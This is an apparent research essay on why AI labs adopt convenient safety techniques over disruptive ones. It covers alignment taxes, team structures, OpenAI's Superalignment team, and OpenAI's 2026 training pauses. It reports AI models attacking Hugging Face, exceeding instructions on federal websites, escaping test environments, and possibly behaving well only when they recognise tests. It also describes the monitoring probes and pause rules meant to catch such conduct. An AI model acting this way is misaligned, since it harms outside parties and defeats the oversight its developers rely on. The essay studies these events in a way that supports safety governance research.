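The code also encourages companies to find more efficient ways to achieve the same safety, which it recognises as advancing the state of the art. Anthropic made this kind of improvement when it replaced a classifier with a more efficient probe. A company trying to develop a formal guarantee for a frontier model would get credit under the code only once the guarantee worked, and would still need the classifiers until then.

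## How do incentives and team structure shape what gets adopted?

The European code, customers, employees and the labs' own leaders put pressure on labs to adopt safety techniques. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research organisation Redwood Research, has proposed a simple model in which a lab uses a technique when the pressure to use it is greater than the inconvenience.

Incentives explain much of the pattern, because the techniques that disrupt a lab's work least also tend to please its customers. Team structure probably matters too, since a technique is easier to block when several departments must agree to it. But there is less evidence about team structure, and the best-known disputes at OpenAI were more about computing budgets and confidential information than about which techniques to use.

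### Pressure and inconvenience

Shlegeris's model applies to techniques that could in principle produce a competitive AI, even if they require unfamiliar tools. His deliberately silly example is a safe way of building AI that requires writing the training code in Haskell, a language less prone to bugs than Python. Machine learning isn't fundamentally harder in Haskell, but the existing libraries are in Python, so switching would take a lot of annoying work.

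A technique might also complicate a process or require skills the organisation lacks. Shlegeris expects leading labs to be good at machine learning research, running enormous training jobs, raising money and selling products, but thinks safety may require quite different abilities. For example, a lab may need capable, independent testers whose concerns it takes seriously, which is inconvenient because they will sometimes tell the lab to stop.

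On this model, a lab that neglects a good technique may care little about safety, or it may care but not enough to accept the trouble of adopting the technique. If the technique makes models uncompetitive, even strong pressure may not get it adopted. OpenAI's weight-sparse networks have this problem because they need at least 100 times as much compute as ordinary networks. An interpretability gate with known error rates would not, so its adoption would depend on how much trouble the lab was willing to accept.

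Shlegeris also suspected that machine learning researchers dislike dealing with human labellers and therefore underuse techniques that depend on them. OpenAI built a labelling operation for InstructGPT anyway, because customers wanted the result, and Anthropic later replaced many human labels with an AI model's judgements. Weighing inconvenience against pressure can explain this, but it can explain almost any outcome, because one can always say that the pressure must have been high when a lab adopts an awkward technique. The four questions used earlier measure inconvenience before anyone knows whether labs will adopt a technique, and a fair test would need to measure pressure independently of the outcome too.

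### Three alignment taxes

Some of the inconvenience can be measured. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development effort and delay.

He suggests measuring lost performance by how much extra computing the safer model needs to match the original. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers to a tenth of the questions and one to the rest, it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times as much computing, so the tax is 30%.

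The development tax covers researchers' time, labellers' pay and computing. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost roughly 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Reinforcement learning had used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining, so most of the money presumably went to people and software. Leike thought most of the cost didn't depend on the model's size, so the tax would shrink as a share of the budget as models got bigger.

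The delay also shrank. OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, but by the time Leike described these taxes, it could produce a fairly good model in about three months because it could reuse data and code. He warned that such gains would not last, because people would eventually struggle to judge the models' work and labs would need new methods.

The five techniques incur these taxes in different proportions. Preference fine-tuning took a lot of development at first, but much less once the labs had the labellers and the code. The main taxes from classifiers are extra computing and occasional needless refusals. An interpretability gate would barely affect performance, but it could delay a release. A new architecture requires a lot of development and risks worse performance. Formal verification of a whole model would incur all three taxes.

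According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of preference fine-tuning for deep learning, distinguishes two responses to an alignment tax. Safety advocates can persuade developers to accept it, or researchers can reduce it. Anthropic reduced the tax on classifiers when it added a probe. Researchers have less scope to reduce the tax of a release gate. They can make the test faster, but the gate is meant to delay any model that fails.

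Labs do sometimes accept a large computing overhead for safety. In August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, safety monitoring was adding about 20% to the computing the company used in development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That is close to the overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers. The attack had greatly increased the pressure on OpenAI, and the company could add monitoring without redesigning its models.

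### What does a delay cost?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a three-month delay costs

14 × 3/12 = 3.5 points

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If Anthropic had delayed its release by three months, it would have lost most of a lead that size. In fact the lead disappeared much sooner. On 17 November, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up. If Fable 5.2 had launched in February, it would have been no better than a model OpenAI had offered since the autumn.

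These points measure how far a lab's products fall behind, not how far its research does, since a lab that holds back one model can continue training the next. The lab also doesn't fall behind if its rivals wait as long, which is why Anthropic made some of its promises to delay depend on what competitors do.

An interpretability gate would seldom delay a release by a full three months. The hypothetical detector described earlier flagged 116 of every 1,000 models. If each flag led to a three-month delay, and so a loss of 3.5 points, the average loss per model would be 0.116 × 3.5, or about 0.4 points. Running the test could cause a larger loss than acting on it, because if interpretability researchers needed two extra weeks for every model, each release would lose about half a point.

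On average, then, the loss from a gate looks acceptable. But the lab would take that loss all at once, on a particular model, perhaps in the week a competitor launched its own. Senior staff would be weighing a loss they could estimate against a danger that might not exist. A short delay would make the choice easier. Anthropic's hold on the internal use of Mythos Preview lasted 24 hours, which is worth about 0.04 points on the same scale.

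### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

A lab can also gain from adopting a safety technique. Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind of safety research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Their categories don't correspond exactly to the five techniques. Classifiers come closest to their robustness category, and architecture changes fall partly under safety by design and partly under unlearning dangerous knowledge. With those adjustments, their analysis looks like this:

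| Technique | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference fine-tuning | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer answers that the law may forbid, such as advice on committing crimes | Large and immediate |
| Classifiers | Fewer public failures | Evidence of reliability where rules are strict | Lets customers use models for riskier work, at some cost in refusals |
| Interpretability | Customers hardly notice, but recruits do | Could satisfy rules that require explanations, or encourage governments to write them | Indirect; understanding a model may help engineers improve it |
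| Formal verification | Little public attention | Little until it works well enough for governments to require it | None soon; provable systems may be less capable |
| Architecture changes for safety | Little, unless they prevent an embarrassing leak | Removing dangerous knowledge could support a safety case | Little, except that a less risky model can go to more customers |

All three incentives favor preference fine-tuning and none favors formal verification, which matches the order in which labs adopted them. All three also favor interpretability research, which can attract recruits and perhaps improve a lab's models, but a lab can get these benefits without letting the results block its plans. Of the three, only regulation could reward a lab for letting them block its plans, and so far no law requires this.

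Incentives also affect who designs the tests. Delaney and colleagues expect labs to prefer writing their own safety evaluations to leaving them to outsiders. This may be harmless, since the lab knows technical details that outsiders don't and can design tests that suit how its staff work. But a lab also has a reason to write tests that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass. Paying an outside firm is only a partial remedy, because the firm may be lenient with its client to keep the business, as some financial auditors have been.

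Regulation has so far required little that would disrupt a lab. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its safety practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European code. The company said its Preparedness Framework already included practices that went beyond the law. If so, the new rules mainly required OpenAI to describe its methods rather than change them.

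In their 2024 analysis of incentives, Delaney and colleagues named three areas in which they did not expect companies' incentives to grow much: safety by design, risks from AI systems interacting, and experiments on deliberately misaligned models. A company that built misaligned models might alarm the public, and if its product later caused harm, the experiments could help a court find that it had known of the danger. Yet by October 2026, Anthropic was using such models to check the arguments in its risk reports and publishing the results. The analysis deliberately left out companies' values, which may have mattered here. Or the incentives may have changed as risk reports became an expected part of selling a frontier model.

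### Satisfying the people who complain

Shlegeris's first model treats pressure as a single quantity. He refined the model in 2026 in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, where he argues that the source of the pressure affects which techniques a lab chooses.

The simplest case is a developer that takes the dangers as seriously as a safety researcher would but is in a hurry, for instance because it believes a reckless competitor is a year behind. It will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, so it adopts the techniques that reduce risk most within that limit. Researchers can help this developer by inventing techniques that sacrifice less usefulness. The result is similar if valuable employees threaten to leave unless the company does more for safety, because they understand the work and can choose what to ask for.

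Outsiders who pressure a lab may disagree with it about what is dangerous, or may be unable to check what it does. The lab then has a reason to choose whatever satisfies them. Suppose two safety measures each cost $10 million. One reduces the chance of a serious accident by 3 in 10,000, but only the lab's engineers can tell that it works. The other reduces the chance by 1 in 10,000, and a regulator can check it in an afternoon. A lab that wanted to satisfy the regulator would choose the second, even though the first provides three times the protection for the same money.

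Redwood Research gives several examples of how incentives shape safety decisions. A company that wants to quiet its own staff will adopt the measures that do so most cheaply, even if the staff haven't thought much about the problem. An outside assessor has to focus on risks it can explain to its audience. A legislature has to name its preferred protections in advance, and company lobbyists may then change them. In such cases, whether a lab adopts a technique depends partly on how easy it is to explain and verify, and on who happens to like it.

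Outside pressure favors techniques whose results outsiders can understand or check. This is another reason classifiers have succeeded, since anyone can understand a count of blocked attacks. It is also a disadvantage for interpretability, whose results even specialists dispute. Formal verification should benefit from outside pressure if it ever becomes practical, because an outsider can check a proof without trusting the lab. But a lab might then prove something narrow and easy to specify, and regulators might give it too much credit.

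Safety researchers who want labs to use their work can therefore either design techniques that demand little of labs or press labs to accept more demanding ones. Shlegeris still thinks researchers should consider how much a technique demands, because a small number of concerned staff could prevent a good deal of harm by implementing the easier ones. Doing so also made his own proposals more practical, after lab employees complained that outsiders' suggestions were impractical. But he worries that it led him to concentrate on what people with little influence can achieve, and he has become more interested in pushing companies to accept larger sacrifices. If many researchers started out designing undemanding techniques as he did, labs had more techniques that fit their pipelines partly because outsiders set out to supply them.

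### Can competition reward safety?

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has done more to encourage safety than to make labs cut corners. A lab that wants to release capable models quickly also needs tools that find and correct bad behaviour quickly, so competition has given labs a reason to build them.

His main example is Petri, an AI agent that holds long, realistic conversations with another model and tries to draw out deception, flattery, sabotage and other faults. A separate model scores the results. Leike, now at Anthropic, said of such tools that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning that engineers can make a change, see whether the score improves and try again. During 2025, the scores of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google improved considerably, though Rinehart makes an exception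 for Elon Musk's xAI.

Rinehart borrows a broader argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that nobody knows in advance which precautions will make people safer. Society has to find out by trying things and correcting mistakes, and each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, a lab that stopped development because the next step might be dangerous would also stop learning how to manage the danger.

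This explains well why labs improve whatever they can measure. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files or lies about finishing a task, so reducing such behaviour improves the product. The explanation is less convincing for faults that customers can't observe. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them would also get a good score, and Anthropic's later models recognised many of their tests. Writing in April 2026, three months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Rinehart himself doubted that the trend would necessarily continue as models become more capable.

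Competition also favors some safety techniques over others. Like a capability benchmark, Petri gives engineers a number and leaves the release decision with the same people. If labs compete to improve that number, they will invest in post-training and automated testing. They will have no similar reason to adopt a veto over launches, because a lab gains no advantage over its rivals by making its own launches easier to stop.

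### Who has to agree?

Henderson and Clark observed that a firm's departments come to mirror the parts of its product. If the same is true of AI labs, a technique that improves one stage of the pipeline will usually have a team that wants it and can install it, while a technique that connects stages in a new way will need several teams to cooperate.

At OpenAI, one department has covered several of these stages. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems from 2024, was responsible for model alignment, rewards based on written rules and tests of dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). When he left in July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years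 that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research leader.

The merger could make techniques that fit the existing pipeline easier to adopt. If the people who design safety training report to the same executive as the people who train the models, they can settle disagreements about post-training through fewer levels of management. But that executive is then responsible both for progress and for warnings about it, which may make it harder to stop a release. No one has yet measured either effect.

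A month later, a dispute arose over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, gives both accounts, which agree about the arrangement. Senior researchers separately lead work on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical risks, and OpenAI says that a third area, AI self-improvement, has its own leaders. All of them report to Jain. Constantin objected that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

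Dividing the work by subject suits classifiers, because labs train them for particular dangers. It suits a search for deception less well, since a deceptive model could cause trouble in any subject. OpenAI also had other staff working on alignment, who may have been looking for deception.

None of these teams decides on a release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several departments, recommends safeguards under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, but the company's leaders can overrule it. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates AI companies, urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the group. This would be disruptive in the sense used here, even without a new test, because it would change who can stop a release.

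At Anthropic, several groups would have to agree before interpretability results became binding. The interpretability team would have to define a failing result, the staff who run the alignment assessments would have to accept it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to give up some discretion. Whoever plans the launch would also need to leave time for the test. A new architecture involves different people, including those who run pretraining, post-training and serving. A proof about a whole model would require all of them and someone to write the specification.

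A technique can be much less likely to be adopted when several teams have to accept it. If each team had an independent 80% chance of accepting a change, a technique that needed four teams would be adopted only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), even though each team would probably accept it. This calculation is simplified, since real teams influence one another and a determined chief executive can overrule them all.

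Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that many of the roadmap's goals need large company-wide efforts in which people must coordinate "across reporting lines". The company publishes goals and deadlines partly as a "forcing function" to make itself carry out these efforts. It thinks its Responsible Scaling Policy worked this way for the ASL-3 protections, which include its classifiers.

Classifiers fit at a single stage of the pipeline, but they took more than one team, and Anthropic found a public commitment useful in finishing them and the accompanying security measures. This weakens the idea that labs adopt techniques that fit their pipelines because those techniques require no coordination. It also suggests that labs could get more disruptive techniques finished too if they set themselves public deadlines.

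By 19 October 2026, Anthropic's roadmap had dated goals for security, safeguards and policy. It also had a cross-department goal to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It had no dated goal for alignment, because Anthropic had retired the one that included interpretability. The work continues, but for now it lacks the kind of public deadline that the company credits with getting its classifiers finished.

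### OpenAI's Superalignment team

A lab can also protect a disruptive idea by giving it a separate team with its own resources, much as the Christensen Institute recommends. OpenAI tried this in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would have four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Leike co-led the team.

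OpenAI wrote that RLHF would not work on such systems because people could not reliably judge the systems' behavior. It planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use a great deal of computing power to have it study alignment. The team would also use AI to help people evaluate other AI systems, automate the search for dangerous patterns inside models, and test its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over the four years.

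*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but its leaders routinely refused the team's requests. One source said the shortage had prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Tech Brew's April 2026 summary of a New Yorker investigation puts the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

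The pledge was so vague that this is hard to judge. Nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. A share of 1% to 2% would fall short on the first two readings. It would be consistent with the third, but the team did not last long enough to show whether the rest would follow. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff, about 25 people. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the work into its wider research.

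Leike said publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied to Leike in a post. They said the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future models safe.

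Tests of the next model fit the pipeline and help the lab ship that model, while research on models that don't exist yet uses chips that products also need. But Altman and Brockman also had a respectable scientific reason for preferring to work on the next model. Researchers can find out whether a method works by trying it on a real model, but a theory about a future one may turn out to be irrelevant.

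In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips got worse afterwards, while another said it had existed from the start. Several thought only Sutskever had enough influence to win the team its budget. This resembles Christensen and Bower's account of disk-drive makers, in which a project depended on managers willing to champion it. But the team's trouble could equally have resulted from a bitter company dispute that had nothing to do with pipelines.

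The Superalignment team's budget also doesn't show which techniques OpenAI preferred, since the team was working on several at once. OpenAI continued interpretability research after dissolving the team, and published work on misaligned personas and weight-sparse networks the following year. The episode is better evidence that a separate team needs to control its own resources. The team had famous leaders and a public promise of computing power, but it still had to request that power from the executives responsible for OpenAI's other research and products.

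OpenAI's later spending on monitoring can be compared with its 2023 pledge, although the percentages measure different things. The pledge was a share of a fixed amount of computing, while the 20% overhead in 2026 was added to the cost of developing models. OpenAI accepted that overhead soon after an attack that publicly embarrassed it. In 2023, the danger was hypothetical, and no customer or regulator could tell how many chips the Superalignment team had.

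### The dismissals of October 2026

Employees can put pressure on a lab only if they feel able to speak. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

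OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give details or connect the dismissals with METR, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

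Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking the news about Astra's architecture and said they believed they had stayed within the mandates of their jobs. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which had been part of his job. Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had granted her that access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni wrote that he believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term interests.

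Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI has published no evidence for its findings and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person does valuable safety work.

The case involves a disruptive technique, though it has little bearing on whether OpenAI prefers classifiers to interpretability. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, which might mean giving up some more efficient architectures. Korbak had studied why the reasoning of Astra and similar models had become less informative. A lab can build a classifier by itself, but a limit on architectures works best if competitors accept it too, so someone has to discuss it with them. The letter describes this as work that "can only succeed through extensive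 communication with external parties".

Whether or not OpenAI was justified, the dismissals will make agreements of this kind harder to reach if they make staff afraid to hold such conversations. Korbak and colleagues say that their former colleagues have already become afraid to speak, but they are not neutral, and the people they describe would be reluctant to confirm it. They also say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, so open disagreement had recently been common at the company. Outsiders will find it easier to check whether Altman keeps his 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access to OpenAI, much like an employee's.

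## Is disruption the cause, or are the slower techniques simply not ready?

Budget disputes and reporting lines can show that a lab finds a safety technique inconvenient, but not that this is why the lab doesn't use it, since the technique may not work. If labs were just waiting for techniques to be ready, they would adopt even awkward ones soon after they worked, whereas if disruption were the cause, some working techniques would still go unused because of the trouble they would create.

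The histories of the five techniques mostly fail to separate these explanations, because the techniques that fit the pipeline also worked and the disruptive ones mostly didn't:

| | Fits the pipeline | Disrupts the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Preference fine-tuning, classifiers and activation probes: labs adopted them | Both explanations can't be right about these |
| Doesn't work well enough yet | Sparse autoencoder features as detectors of harmful requests: Google DeepMind lost interest | Interpretability gates, proofs about whole models and weight-sparse networks: labs haven't adopted them |

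The Google DeepMind case shows that fitting the pipeline isn't enough to get a technique adopted, since a detector built from autoencoder features would have fitted as easily as a simple probe.

Disruptive techniques that work are the most useful cases for comparing the two explanations. If a lab adopted one within months of the first good results, with no scandal or law to push it, that would support the readiness explanation, while if a lab ignored one for years and then adopted it when something other than the technique's performance changed, that would support the disruption explanation. An accident greatly increases the pressure on a lab without making any technique work better, so a technique that a lab adopts straight after an accident was probably usable before.

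A technique's disruptiveness could also keep it from becoming ready, because a lab has little reason to fund the development of a method it never expects to use. This is more plausible for formal verification, on which labs have published very few papers, than for interpretability, which they have studied heavily.

None of the five techniques is clearly both effective and disruptive. Data filtering comes closest, but classifiers can often achieve the same result. The labs' security measures and other industries provide better examples.

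### Anthropic's moonshot projects

Air-gapping, or disconnecting computers from outside networks, is an old way to protect secrets. It makes remote theft much harder but disrupts ordinary work, because staff can no longer freely download software or move files in and out.

By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had chosen and started two "moonshot" security projects, saying that the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target it. In one, staff would build a mock research environment to learn what working under extreme security would be like. In the other, then called "provable inference", they would look for a way to confirm that an answer came from the model that was supposed to have written it.

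On 5 May, the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to make time for smaller security fixes. It also thought that powerful AI might arrive before isolated networks became feasible.

On 19 October, Anthropic said it had broadly achieved the substance of the first project. Staff had built a prototype of their main workflows under extreme security and looked at the systems that would take longest to change. They spent most of their effort measuring the lost productivity, though the update gave no figure, and postponed the matching physical protections to do other work. They had also listed the controls they would need and begun putting them into production.

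The delay partly fits the disruption explanation, because Anthropic already knew that an air gap protects secrets and needed to find out how one would affect its staff's work. But the company also said that the same engineers could improve security more by fixing many small things, which is a reason any careful organisation might give. Even a well-understood technique can be unready at a particular company if the company would need two years to rebuild its systems around it, and in that case "too disruptive" and "not ready" describe the same problem.

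Anthropic got further with the second project, though its aim was looser. The prototype runs on production inference, the computing that answers real requests. While developing it, staff also began digitally signing all the company's internal token traffic, which means attaching a code that shows whether the data was altered on the way. The signatures have caught one fault so far, which was extremely rare and harmless.

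The company renamed the project "inference verification" because it wanted high assurance, with or without a proof, that nobody had tampered with the token stream. Engineers have good reason to prefer a check that works today to a proof that may take years. Still, ARIA made a similar change when it kept its toolkit and dropped its gatekeepers. In both of Anthropic's projects, the parts that could be added to existing systems reached production within 200 days, while a fully isolated research environment remained a prototype.

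Neither project followed a known theft of Anthropic's weights. The company took on disruptive work because it expected an attack, which counts against the idea that labs act only after an embarrassment. But the work was modest in scale, and the company let it fall behind when easier improvements needed the same people.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's changes followed incidents. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

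OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Staff moved safety and alignment research to more secure environments first, and many other workloads were still waiting to be moved.

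OpenAI extended its monitoring at the same time. The earlier monitoring concentrated on the work OpenAI considered riskiest and didn't cover every training run in which a model used tools. Now, activation probes check every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

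This rule comes closer to a gate than anything in the company's use of interpretability before a release. A probe, a tool that began in interpretability research, can now start a process that stops training, and uncertainty counts in favour of stopping. But the probe's result doesn't settle the decision alone, and the probe is meant to detect misbehaviour in progress rather than a hidden disposition. The later investigators also read the model's written reasoning, which research by Anthropic and others has found doesn't always reveal a model's real motives, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

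On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It resumed on 1 October. At the rate Epoch AI measured, 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points on its capabilities index (14 × 11/365). The pause set OpenAI back by more than that because it also halted training, which can continue when a lab only delays a release.

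OpenAI already had a safety case for the work. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect this one, but the assumption about the network was wrong. A safety case can therefore fail because a premise is false, but it helps that staff have written the premises down, so they can tell which one was wrong and what to fix.

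On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI had adopted the practice of producing such documentation, but not yet to the standard of the full safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power, which the paper described as "an aspirational north star".

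In October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The company described the full system on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment, and another before its public release. Teams of OpenAI's own models test the training environment by trying to break out of it. If the system that can halt a research model becomes unavailable, the model's output stops. OpenAI also said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they met its safety standards, and that asking for stronger evidence slows releases.

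Several of these measures are disruptive in the sense used here, because OpenAI had to rebuild research systems and staff have to wait for a review before using a finished model. But OpenAI didn't have to invent the measures. It could always have paused a run. It also knew how to train a model to search without a live connection, since the model in the September incident was already supposed to be working from a stored copy of the web. The measures were available before July, but OpenAI applied them generally only when the pressure rose, as the disruption explanation predicts.

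However, an accident also gives a lab new information, which weakens the inference. Until July, OpenAI could reasonably have believed that its isolated computing environments would hold, but after that it knew they would not. On 7 August it also concluded that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability, so the danger had grown. A lab that adds protection when it learns of a greater danger isn't necessarily overcoming inertia.

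Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI paused training because of what it had learned or because it was embarrassed. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the September pause became public hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the labs to slow down. The federal government wasn't going to force them, since President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". On the day OpenAI published its new system, however, California announced a lawsuit over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents had escaped from test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

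Under the greatest pressure it had ever faced over safety, OpenAI accepted pauses, isolation, heavier monitoring and more reviews. It did not announce that it would require proofs about its models or set an interpretability threshold for releases. If inconvenience had been the only obstacle to those techniques, OpenAI would likely have made some move toward adopting them then. The absence of any such move suggests that the techniques were held back at least partly because, as the researchers working on them say, they can't yet do the job.

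### Rust in Android

Google's Android operating system provides a longer record of a disruptive technique that worked. Programmers wrote much of Android in C and C++, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Attackers can use such mistakes to take over a phone. Rust, a newer language, gives programmers similar control over the hardware, but its compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects most code that could make these mistakes.

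Switching programming languages lowers the value of engineers' skills and of the tools around the old code. Google made its switch to Rust easier by leaving most old code alone and using Rust for new code. Even so, the change took years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google's engineers added very little Rust between 2020 and 2022. In 2024, the net growth in Rust code was about the same as in C++, and in 2025 it was slightly larger.

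Memory safety flaws made up more than 70% of Android's security flaws in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

Google found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million, but that would still be about 900 times lower than in C and C++. People have also had less time to look for flaws in the Rust code, but that doesn't account for a difference this large.

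The change also made engineers faster. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, says the company adopted Rust for its security and calls these gains the biggest surprise. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Engineers may have chosen Rust for the tasks that suited it, although many of the same people write both languages.

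Android counts against the claim that firms accept disruption only when customers get a better or cheaper product. Google started using Rust there to improve security and discovered the savings later. It may still have spread Rust faster once it saw the savings, and because it sells phones, it has a commercial interest in making them secure.

Google could make this disruptive change in small pieces, each useful immediately, because an operating system can contain two languages for a decade. An AI lab usually can't replace a neural network a few per cent at a time, but it can make similar piecemeal changes to the software around the network, which includes Anthropic's new security controls and OpenAI's isolated environments.

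The redesign didn't remove the need for add-on protections either. In the one Rust near-miss, a separate safeguard in Android's memory system would have stopped attackers from exploiting the flaw anyway.

### Filters or a redesigned factory

Factories face a similar choice over pollution. An end-of-pipe measure, such as a filter on a chimney, cleans up waste after the factory produces it. Cleaner production changes the process so that it creates less waste. A filter resembles a classifier because a factory can install it without changing the production process.

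*End‐of‐pipe or cleaner production* (Frondel, Horbach and Rennings, 2007) reports that about 77% of the facilities surveyed in several industrialised countries said they invested mainly in cleaner production, which changes the production process itself, rather than in end-of-pipe equipment such as filters. If convenience had decided the choice, most would have bought filters. The OECD, which ran the survey, also reported in 2009 that manufacturers had shifted from end-of-pipe solutions towards managing a product's effects over its whole life.

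The reasons behind the choices matter more for AI than the percentage. Facilities that wanted to save money, or that had systems for managing their environmental effects, were more likely to choose cleaner production. Strict regulation was more closely associated with filters. These are correlations, but the likely explanation is that wasting less material lowers running costs, while a factory facing a legal limit and a deadline can buy a filter and measure the result.

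AI labs follow the first half of this pattern closely, redesigning their networks when a new design promises more capability for the money. The second half suggests that regulation may not bring about deeper changes. A rule that sets a measurable limit on harmful answers would probably lead labs to add more classifiers. To get labs to change how they build models, a government might have to reward the change itself, or wait until the change also saves money.

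The survey can't settle the question of timing because it records what facilities said they had done, not how long they had waited after a cleaner process became available. Facilities that mainly chose cleaner production may also have made only minor changes. But the survey does show that firms don't always prefer add-ons.

### Paying customers outside the labs

Christensen's theory also predicts that a disruptive product sells first to customers the leading firms neglect. A safety method could develop the same way. Hospitals or banks might pay for a version too crude for a frontier lab, and the labs might adopt the method once that money had funded improvements.

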